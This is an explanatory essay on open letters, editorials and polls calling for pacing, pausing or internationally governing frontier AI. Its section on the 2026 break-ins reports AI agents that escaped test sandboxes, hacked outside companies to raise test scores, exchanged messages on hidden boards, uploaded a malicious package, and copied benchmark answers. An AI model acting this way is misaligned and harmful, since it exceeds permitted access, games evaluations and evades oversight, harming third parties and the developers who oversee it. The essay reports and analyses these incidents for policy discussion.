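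The signatories of the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" say that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. They want the US government to support work with other countries on tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the drafters won over many signatories through three concessions: they asked for preparation instead of action, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigns had written "pause", and did not spell out how bad the threat might be.

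People with very different views signed the same text. In comments that Mowshowitz collected, OpenAI employee Vie McCoy wrote that she was not in favour of stopping. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which holds that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, called the statement "softpedaling". He objected in particular to the phrase "emerging risks", suspecting that the public would take it to mean today's security failures, while many signatories meant the end of human control. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous, but defended it as necessary to get those signatories.

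The wording confused journalists too. Hadas Gold reported for CNN that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, while The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stressed that they had not asked for a stop or pause. The text contains no threshold, deadline or named institution, so an official who wanted to comply could count almost any new initiative as compliance.

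### The main letters from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Letter and organiser | Signatories | Demand | Verification | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, Future of Life Institute | Over 1,100 at launch: researchers, executives, public figures | AI labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | "Public and verifiable" pause, no method given | No major developer paused |
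| May 2023 | *Statement on AI Risk*, Center for AI Safety | Over 350 researchers, executives and engineers | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | None | Britain announced an AI safety summit eight days later |
| October 2023 | AI treaty letter, group led by Tolga Bilge | Researchers, forecasters, a former US official, an Anthropic board member | A treaty with compute limits and shared safety research | A compliance commission modelled on the IAEA | The British summit set up no treaty working group |
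| October 2023 to July 2025 | Four statements, International Dialogues on AI Safety | Small groups of senior Chinese and Western scientists | Model registration, red lines, national authorities and an international body | Data-centre monitoring, audits, research funds | Later campaigners took up red lines |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines, three research and policy groups | Over 200 people, including former heads of state, and 70 organisations | International agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | "Clear and verifiable" red lines, no method given | No agreement by early December 2026 |
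| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement, Future of Life Institute | Over 50,000, from scientists to Prince Harry | Ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | None | Two members of Congress proposed a US ban in September 2026 |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier", AI company staff | 1,134 at launch, over 1,300 later | US support for international tools to pace AI development | Implied in "technical and governance tools" | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it; no pacing mechanism yet |
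| October 2026 | Letter on AI and cybersecurity, academic scientists | About 400 from 34 countries at launch, 499 within a week | Isolate cyber-capable models; create a body for containment standards and an incident registry | Compulsory reporting, no inspectors | No such body by early December 2026 |

### From a pause to red lines

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* appeared two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It quoted OpenAI's remark that leading developers might one day have to limit the growth of training compute, and added, "That point is now." Its signatories included Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies (Fortune, 2023).

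The letter's threshold was unclear. Its text covers systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, but *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), which the organisers published within days, described a pause on models "larger" than GPT-4. These definitions cover different systems, because a small model can outperform a large one. Outsiders could apply neither with confidence, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training compute. The pause was supposed to be verifiable, but the organisers had not specified what to measure.

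In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement saying only that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It made no specific demands. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that top executives of three leading AI companies were among more than 350 signatories.

That prompted the Los Angeles Times (2023) to ask whether the warning was a marketing ploy, an objection critics have raised ever since. An executive who calls his product a threat to humanity is also calling it extraordinarily powerful, and warning of a distant catastrophe can distract from the harm the product does now. Critics also charge that big companies want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford.

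The objection explains why an executive might sign, but not why so many professors did. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. An executive's signature on a sentence that commits the company to nothing is weak evidence of what the executive believes, but campaigners can still quote it when the company opposes regulation.

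Two more detailed texts came out at the end of October 2023, just before the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. One, from Bilge's group, called for a treaty that would cap the compute anyone could use to train a model, and would set up a commission to monitor compliance and a joint safety research laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. That text's best-known signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng and a former US National Security Council official, Geoffrey Odlum. The organisers' list of leading signatories included no head of a frontier AI company.

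The second text came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. At Oxford, they recommended that governments require registration of models above a capability threshold, monitor large data centres and make developers submit to independent audits, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The participants could be precise because they were few and negotiated in the same room. But they also wanted registration to cover open-source copies and derivatives of a model, and it is hard to see how a government could enforce that once thousands of people had downloaded the weights.

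In Beijing in March 2024, the group proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its creators. In Venice that September, it called for an authority in each country to detect AI incidents and an international body to connect these authorities. It also wanted governments and donors to pay for research on verification, as Fortune (2024) reported. In a fourth statement, from Shanghai in July 2025, the group again asked for verifiable red lines.

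The group's lasting value may be its membership. The signatory list of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* includes Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, as well as Hinton and Bengio. None of them can commit a government. But an agreement would need both the United States and China, and scientists from both sides had at least agreed on what to forbid.

Red lines have a political advantage over a pause because people who disagree about how fast AI should advance can still agree that no AI system should launch nuclear weapons. The organisers of the September 2025 Global Call used this advantage to recruit former presidents and ministers from several countries, Nobel laureates, and staff from Baidu, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Jackson sorts the organisers' examples of red lines into dangerous uses, such as mass surveillance or impersonating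 a human, and dangerous behaviour by the system itself, such as replicating without human help. The organisers wanted binding rules because voluntary ones had a poor record. Research that Jackson cites found that companies kept their safety promises about 52% of the time.

The call left it to governments to choose the red lines, and some would be much easier to check than others. Testers can put a model in a sealed environment and see whether it can copy itself, but no test of a model can show whether an interior ministry is using it for surveillance. The organisers suggested that states draft the lines, scientists publish standards for checking them and international forums endorse them by the end of 2026, with a treaty to follow. Governments have not yet agreed on a list.

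A month later the Future of Life Institute went further and asked for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that such AI could be built safely. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety described the statement in its newsletter. Business Today's *'Father of AI' Geoffrey Hinton joins global plea to ban Superintelligent AI* (2025) lists among the signatories Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and, unusually, a serving OpenAI employee, Leo Gao.

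The statement's call to ban superintelligence is easy for the public to understand but hard to turn into a rule. There is no agreed test for superintelligence, and nobody can tell in advance whether a training run will produce it. An enforceable ban would therefore have to limit something that inspectors can observe, such as compute, but the statement does not say what to limit.

### The break-ins of 2026

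Until 2026 most of these letters were about dangers that had not yet occurred. That July, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, try to turn 898 real software vulnerabilities into working attacks. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model got out of their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, and Axios reports that they were trying to score higher on the test. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on hidden boards. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78*, nobody had told the agents to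 attack anyone, and they were outside their restricted environment for several days before OpenAI noticed.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real companies, the earliest in April. A partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and it reached 15 systems before it was removed. Meta disclosed a similar breach in August, and Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren't made, scientists warn*. In China, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got around its test restrictions and copied the answers from the code-sharing site GitHub.

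A coalition led by two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and The Alliance for Secure AI, reacted quickly to the incidents, urging the Trump administration to investigate OpenAI. The lawmakers who sponsored three state AI laws called the incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

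"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It does not mention the breach, and its main concern is AI that builds better AI, but the timing probably helped attract signatories. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, linked the breach to the statement, which he thought read almost like a call for help.

### What the insiders did

In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, signed a letter asking AI companies not to punish employees for criticising them, according to The Hill. A letter in July 2026 drew more than a thousand signatures, and Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed it.

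Signatories were still a small minority of staff. The researcher Andrew Trask divided the number of signatures by each company's headcount on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and its DeepMind unit. These figures probably understate support among researchers, because the headcounts include salespeople and others whom the organisers had less reason to approach. The figures also don't show the views of the 96% of staff who did not sign.

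The companies' own positions were also not entirely consistent. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* points out that the same labs had championed openness days earlier. The open letter, described by the blogger Simon Willison, defended open models, but Anthropic did not sign it. Defending open models conflicts with asking for a way to slow AI, since nobody can recall an open model once it is released.

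Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, is one of the Anthropic names on akrolsmir's copy of the list. He resigned in September 2026 and wrote on social media that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to a sympathetic opinion article in Common Dreams, the post had 153 million views in 36 hours. Coxon thought the danger could rise sharply in 2027 or 2028, once AI systems could do AI research themselves.

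Some colleagues who stayed supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgement that nobody can check, but his remark about the missing plan concerns his own field and employer, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

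A few days later Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He had long argued that Anthropic could make companies compete on safety, but he now wrote that this was no longer enough: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace among companies, and then cooperating internationally. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did, and Altman promised to match that commitment. Musk and Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. President Trump, whose government the staff had petitioned in July, answered that the only guardrail AI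 needs is a strong and smart president.

The essay revived the charge that sellers of AI profit from warnings about it. The commercial interest is sometimes clear, as in OpenAI's August 2026 letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The signatories warn of a wave of AI-enabled attacks and describe AI as a new source of help for defenders, so a hospital that took the warning seriously might well buy more of the signatories' products.

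Sacrifices by AI companies and their staff are better evidence of sincerity than signatures on open letters. Coxon gave up his job, and OpenAI paused some of its own model training after the Hugging Face breach, according to Altman. Neither is easy to explain as advertising. However, both OpenAI and Anthropic hold that no company can sustain a lasting slowdown alone. They may well be correct, since a company that stops while its rivals continue could lose its customers and its influence over the technology. But under this argument, every company can keep going until governments act. Axios notes major obstacles to government action, including a stock market about 40% tied to AI and the fear that a pause would hand the lead to China.

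### Containment standards and an incident registry

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), dated 13 October, came mostly from university scientists and made narrower demands than any earlier letter. It had three recommendations. Organisations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models should contain them securely and, at first, disconnect them from the internet by default (airgapping). Governments and experts should create an international body to write standards for safely giving such models more access. Organisations must report to this body every security incident in which containment fails, and the body would keep a record and eventually publish it.

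The list grew from about 400 names at release to 499 by 19 October, according to InfoCom. Like the campaigners against nuclear fallout, these scientists could point to harm that had already happened, and they asked for less than a halt to the technology.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He argues that the incidents are mainly engineering failures rather than signs of existential risk. Much of the evidence supports him. A network engineer could have closed the connection that Anthropic's partner left open, and Meta's breach followed from a similar error. The drafters concede that the incidents can be seen as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices".

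OpenAI's agents attacked a company unrelated to their task because they were trying to raise a score. Stronger containment would have stopped them this time without changing that behaviour, so the signatories want research on alignment (making models pursue what their developers intend) as well as on containment. LeCun's objection is a stronger argument against a pause or a ban than against this letter. Aircraft also crash because of engineering failures, which is one reason aviation has international standards and compulsory accident reports.

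The first recommendation is hard to apply, even though an inspector can easily check whether a machine has an internet connection. The letter does not define "cyber-capable", and most frontier models can now find software flaws. The recommendation also covers organisations that deploy models, and a commercial chatbot cannot work without a connection to its customers. Taken literally, airgapping by default would take many products off the market until the new body had written its standards. The signatories may have meant mainly models in testing, where all the breaches they describe took place.

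The registry has a different weakness, which is that its compulsory reports are written by the companies themselves, and the letter provides no inspectors to check for omissions. Companies can also report only the failures they know about. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack after Hugging Face raised the alarm, and Anthropic found its three cases only because it looked for them. A company that never searched its test records would have nothing to report, and its registry entry would look the same as that of a company with no failures.

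Victims could fill some of the gaps, because a break-in leaves traces on computers the AI company does not control. But two of the companies that Claude models broke into learned of the break-ins from Anthropic. A registry would probably need reports from victims as well as developers, and someone with the authority to search test records.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already discussed a similar idea, a "technology stability board", in September with his counterparts in the G7, a group of wealthy democracies that includes the United States. According to BetaKit, the board would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models and have a system for reporting incidents. China is not in the G7, so Moonshot AI would have had no duty to tell the board about Kimi K3.

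## Newspaper editorials, columnists and books

Newspapers and authors can keep pressing a demand after news coverage of an open letter has faded. They also choose a comparison to help readers understand the problem, and name a government or institution that should act. In the autumn of 2026 they usually compared AI to nuclear weapons, but they disagreed widely about who should act.

On 17 September, five days after Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier, The Irish Times (2026) ran an editorial headed "time for a pause". Its subheading called for international agreement on regulation because "the industry cannot set its own rules".

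### Whose opinion it is

An editorial gives a newspaper's own view. A staff writer drafts it, and the paper publishes it unsigned. A column gives the view of one regular writer, and a guest article gives the view of an outsider. The Irish Times editorial, unlike the paper's columns, therefore states the paper's position.

Syndication makes it harder to tell how many people hold an opinion. The Irish Times reprints Martin Wolf's Financial Times columns, and Singapore's CNA carries Andreas Kluth's columns from Bloomberg. A reader who sees the same argument in several papers might count several papers in favour when it came from one columnist.

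The Irish Times wrote about AI often between June and October, but its editorials and columns asked for several different things and did not amount to a campaign. A campaign repeats one demand, as The Guardian did in 2015 when it spent months asking the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust to sell their fossil-fuel shares and ran a petition alongside the articles. The Irish Times published its second editorial on 14 October, as a summit opened in Dublin, and called the questions raised by AI's acceleration "real, serious and potentially existential".

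The nonprofit ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, made the case for a ban in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026. In February 2026, the British peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked his government to lead a moratorium. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt named ControlAI among the organisations behind the 2025 demand for a ban.

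### What the writers asked for

Business Day, a South African daily, argued in an editorial on 15 September that national rules should come first because a global agreement would take a lot of time and effort. Even national rules had proved difficult in South Africa, where parts of the government's draft AI policy turned out to have been written by AI. The paper worried that developers who cooperated on safety might also collude, and it doubted that their investors would accept a slowdown. It therefore wanted governments to set the rules, but in the meantime it wanted developers to explore the minimum safety rules Amodei had suggested. The editorial mentioned his offer to admit safety inspectors but didn't propose its own way to check compliance.

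The Irish Times column *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (21 September 2026) supports an AI slowdown because the risks are unknown, perhaps huge, and hard to contain. It lists reasons to distrust the executives who asked for one. They may want to escape a ruinously expensive race, prevent outside regulation, or form a "cosy cartel" with regulators they control. The columnist replies that banks, drug makers and nuclear plants can also do great damage, and that governments rightly regulate them.

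The suspicion of a cartel is harder to dismiss than this reply suggests. Amodei wants leading companies to be free to agree limits on the rate of progress, but competition law normally forbids rivals from jointly restricting what they produce, whatever their motives. An outside body would have to check that the limits reduced danger rather than just protecting the companies' profits. Amodei's own answer, according to the column, is to put evaluators inside the companies and, between governments, to take "seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

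The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) carried Wolf's June proposal for a "technological disarmament pact" between the United States and China, the two governments that could make an agreement work. He argued that it would make everyone feel more secure. Warheads can be counted, but for AI the two governments would first have to agree on whether to count chips, trained models or research. Neither would feel more secure without a way to check that the other was complying.

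A week later, in The Irish Times' *We have to manage the AI revolution* (2026), Wolf argued that owners, managers and officials should face civil and criminal penalties for damage that AI causes. Courts could impose these penalties without a treaty or inspectors, but only after the damage was done.

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, a guest article in TIME, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argued that the world must govern AI as it has governed other global risks, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü ran the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons from 2010 to 2018. That agency's experience in Syria is a useful guide to what their proposal would involve. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the agency verified their destruction.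 But chemical attacks in the country continued, and inspectors spent years pursuing gaps in the declaration, which they found much harder to prove complete than correct.

In *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, a guest article in the Mail & Guardian, the development writer Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah calls for the UN to lead on AI. He argues that African countries mostly consume frontier models, yet may bear more than their share of the fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs. He asks for common safety tests, compulsory incident reports, and independent evaluators with real access to models. He also wants emergency controls, such as the ability to suspend a system, to be tested before anyone relies on them. He thinks governments can make companies cooperate because the companies need energy, research funding, public contracts and export permits. Most of that leverage belongs to the governments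 that host the companies, and African governments have little of it.

Miotti gives the most detailed account of how a ban on superintelligence could be verified. He wants the United States to prohibit it at home and then build an international agreement against it. Inspectors could follow the narrow supply chain for advanced chips, and satellites could find the data centres, which use as much power as small cities. He cites the Federation of American Scientists, which mapped the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates from freely available images. Members of the agreement would use sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence against anyone who broke the ban. He concedes that better algorithms and smaller hardware might make monitoring impossible within a few years.

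Miotti's political argument is weaker than his technical one. He writes that no country has an interest in anyone developing a technology that could overpower every government. That is true if superintelligence cannot be controlled, but a government that expects to control it has a strong interest in getting it first. President Trump, who has said that "whoever wins AI wins", seems to expect that it can be controlled. Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries would join.

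Some commentators also questioned whether international governance of AI is feasible. *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called it "likely a pipe dream" to build a nuclear-style global institution fast enough to match AI's progress. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, in the Indian business paper Mint, disputes the objection that even a feasible pause might not last because the United States and China desperately fear falling behind each other. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast on nuclear policy, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is both harder and more urgent, and should come before international frameworks.

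The Economist took a middle position in April 2023. Its editorial "How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence" supported new regulation, but for the most extreme risks it suggested only a research body, modelled on CERN, to monitor them.

In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, Anna August (2026), who audits AI systems for a living, also expects no pause. A university once hired her to examine a chatbot that answered questions about the academic calendar, and she found that it had been opening students' personal records. The engineers had already fixed the fault but hadn't recorded it, because no rule required them to. The EU's duty to report serious incidents will not apply to high-risk systems until December 2027, and even then it will not cover a near miss like this one.

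August wants each country to require registration of frontier models before deployment, incident reports by a deadline set by law, and independent audits that cover test environments as well as released products. The 2026 break-ins happened in test environments, so an audit of released products alone would have missed them. Her scheme doesn't require an agreement between the United States and China, but it wouldn't slow AI development in either country.

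| Text | Type | Who should act | Main demand | How compliance would be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Day | Editorial | National governments, with developers acting in the meantime | National rules first, global ones later | No scheme |
| The Irish Times, 21 September | Column | Companies and governments | A slowdown | Amodei's evaluators inside companies |
| Mail & Guardian | Guest article | The United Nations and national governments | Shared tests and standards | Independent evaluators, incident reports |
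| Persuasion | Guest article from a campaign | The United States, then a coalition | A ban on superintelligence | Chip supply, power use, satellite images |
| August | Essay | Each country separately | Registration, reporting and audits | Audits that include test environments |

### A book and a papal letter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book makes the argument that the one-sentence statements leave out. Developers train modern AI systems rather than designing them piece by piece, and training rewards behaviour without giving developers direct control over the goals a system ends up with. Evolution favoured humans who ate energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI trained to be helpful to end up,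 similarly, with aims nobody intended. If it were far more capable than people, they argue, it would pursue those aims with resources that people need to live, and it would win any conflict. Engineers could not learn from this failure, as they usually do, because nobody would survive it.

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt, with advanced chips gathered in places that inspectors can monitor. They suggest that nobody be allowed to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 outside this system. Eight such chips, running all year at 40% of their peak speed, perform about 10²³ operations. At that rate, the earlier example of a 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run would take 60 years. They set the limit this low because they expect algorithms to improve, so that dangerous training will need less compute. But eight chips fit in one standard server, and Miotti's satellites, which can find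 a data centre with the power supply of a city, would not find a server in a basement. If a country refused to stop, Yudkowsky and Soares would accept sabotage and, in the end, air strikes on data centres.

The book became a New York Times bestseller, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, endorsed it. New Scientist's reviewer rejected its conclusion. Clara Collier objected in the magazine Asterisk that the claim about having only one chance depends on a sudden jump in ability, for which the book offers little argument. She argued that if abilities grow gradually, weaker systems will fail first and people can learn from those failures.

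The break-ins of 2026 provide some evidence for both sides. OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to, which fits the claim that training does not reliably produce the aims developers want. But the company survived, investigators published what had happened, and developers changed their procedures. This is the kind of learning Collier had in mind, though it does not show that every later failure will be as mild.

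In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter setting out Catholic teaching) on protecting the human person. Leo chose his name partly in memory of Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical on workers' rights responded to the industrial revolution, and he has compared AI to that upheaval. According to Ohemeng-Boamah, the new letter calls for responsibility, transparency and governance, and insists that technology must serve humanity. Business Day read it as a call to "disarm" AI and a warning that people might end up subordinate to machines.

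Both writers used the encyclical to show that the question is moral as well as technical, but neither took a specific rule from it. Business Day also misattributed it to Leo IV, a ninth-century pope. Still, a pope can reach people computer scientists cannot. In July, according to August, the Vatican and more than 200 Nobel laureates called for a global slowdown in AI development.

An earlier pope, John XXIII, was more specific about verification. In April 1963, nearly four months before the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed, his *Pacem in Terris* called for a ban on nuclear weapons and for disarmament under mutual and effective controls.

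### What carries over from nuclear weapons

The leaders of AI companies use the nuclear comparison as much as their critics do. A September 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian translation, gives examples. Amodei recommends Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his staff and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, a Manhattan Project physicist. Sam Altman often mentions the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI. The comparison also crosses party lines. *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (Maness, 2026), published on the conservative American site Townhall, makes it too.

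Some writers look back to the Baruch Plan of 1946. Henry A. Kissinger's *The Path to AI Arms Control*, written with the political scientist Graham Allison, recounts the plan and its rejection by Gromyko. *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, a Financial Times guest article listed by the Stanford research centre CISAC, calls the American plan "unprecedented and noble" but concedes that China and Russia will probably refuse any AI equivalent in the short run. The plan was less selfless than this suggests, since it let Washington keep its bombs until late in the process. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) uses a more useful episode, the dispute over the number of test-ban inspections.

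The comparison with nuclear weapons applies best to the problem of two rivals who do not trust each other. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* describes this problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players would do better by cooperating but each gains by cheating. For example, two countries might each score 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. In a single round, each country scores higher by racing, whatever the other does.

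If the game repeats, and each side would answer cheating by racing in every later round, holding back is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is at least 50%. But if cheating stays hidden for three rounds, that chance has to be at least 79%. Fast detection therefore makes restraint more rational, even between governments that dislike each other. It cannot help with a government that expects whichever country builds self-improving AI first to win permanently, because that government expects no later rounds.

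Kluth thinks AI is less stable than the Cold War, and prefers the game of Chicken as a metaphor, in which two drivers race towards each other and both die if neither swerves. A country that expects its rival to race should swerve in Chicken, but should race too in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Which game the two governments are playing depends on how dangerous they believe AI to be, so scientific arguments about the danger also bear on strategy. The metaphor is flawed because a country that stops developing AI is still exposed to whatever its rival builds, whereas a driver who swerves is safe.

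In War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons notes that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and that the heads of a few companies decide alone whether to release an AI model. But a president is elected, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while an AI executive answers to investors.

### The case against the comparison

The Foreign Affairs article treats nuclear history as an inspiration but not a template. One of its main objections is that inspectors can track nuclear material far better than the components of AI. The IAEA works in "significant quantities", roughly the amount that could make one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. If someone steals that much, the plant's accounts should show a shortfall. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so no inventory will reveal it. Digi24's *Norocul se poate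 epuiza*, a Romanian summary of the article, notes that models can also be transferred and adapted.

Miotti could answer that his plan counts chips, which are physical objects. That answer is good as long as dangerous models need many chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* questions whether they will always need so many, and adds that companies want to distribute their models widely to make money. Gibbons sees the same conflict over custody, because nuclear-armed states guard their weapons with soldiers and build systems to prevent unauthorised use, while AI companies profit from having as many users as possible.

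AI Frontiers also argues that a state gains a clear strategic advantage when it acquires its first nuclear weapon, while the advantage from AI grows gradually, so AI rules have no comparable natural line to defend. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* replies that the nuclear line was never so clear. Most proliferation crises were disputes about where it lay, and states settled on instruments they were willing to accept, which were not always the most reliable. The long dispute with Iran, for example, was largely about how far it could enrich uranium, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, if they run for longer, material for a bomb. The reply is convincing on this point. An AI threshold need not exist in nature, but governments must agree on one and be able to measure it.

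The Foreign Affairs article also challenges the belief that nuclear control worked. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb within a decade, and only nine have it today. But South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure, Israeli aircraft destroyed those of Iraq and Syria, and the cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb enough to get it. Luck also mattered, as when a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships during the Cuban missile crisis.

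Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* gives a more hopeful reading of the same period. After 1960, many states that could have built nuclear bombs chose not to, so political choices can hold back a technology within reach. Pessimists had assumed that only technical barriers stopped states from building bombs. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation once it was able to build them.

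These accounts agree that politics mattered more than physics, but disagree about how much credit the institutions deserve. For AI, it matters more which states needed restraining. The United States could threaten to withdraw protection from South Korea and Taiwan, but nobody has similar leverage over the United States or China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let five states keep their nuclear weapons. An AI version, such as the proposal by Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind to reserve powerful chips for well-regulated states, might stop the technology from spreading but leave the United States and China free to race. The test-ban talks and later agreements between the superpowers are a closer precedent, because they limited the superpowers themselves.

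The remaining objection is that AI has had no Hiroshima, as the Foreign Affairs article observes, and that the break-ins of 2026 were too remote from most people's lives, and did too little damage, to sustain public pressure for lasting oversight. The test-ban movement, which grew out of alarm over fallout, suggests that such pressure doesn't require a destroyed city. But each new test produced more fallout, which kept the issue in the news for years, whereas a company can announce within weeks that it has fixed the flaw that let its agents escape.

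## Whether campaigns change public opinion and government policy

Campaigners for international oversight of AI hope to make the public concerned enough that politicians will bind their governments to rules. Any of these steps can fail. People may agree with a demand without caring much about it, and a politician may endorse it in a speech but never have to vote on it.

### What the polls measure

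In an autumn 2026 survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

Support for a pause is harder to measure, because it depends on what other options people are given. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) describes a Public First poll for Politico in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* covers a Quinnipiac University poll,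 and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers the broadcaster's survey with YouGov.

| Poll | Date and sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress (Common Dreams) | September 2026, over 1,300 likely US voters | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First (IrtaFax) | 13–15 September 2026, over 2,000 people in each country | Pause, because AI is already advanced enough, or continue, because stronger models would bring large benefits | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |
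| Quinnipiac (El Balad) | Autumn 2026, Americans | Pause or slow down while safety is assessed, keep the present pace, or speed up | 30% pause, 47% slow down, 14% same pace, 5% faster |
| YouGov (CBS News) | 16–18 September 2026, 2,051 US adults | Whether to slow AI or stop it | Very few would stop it completely |

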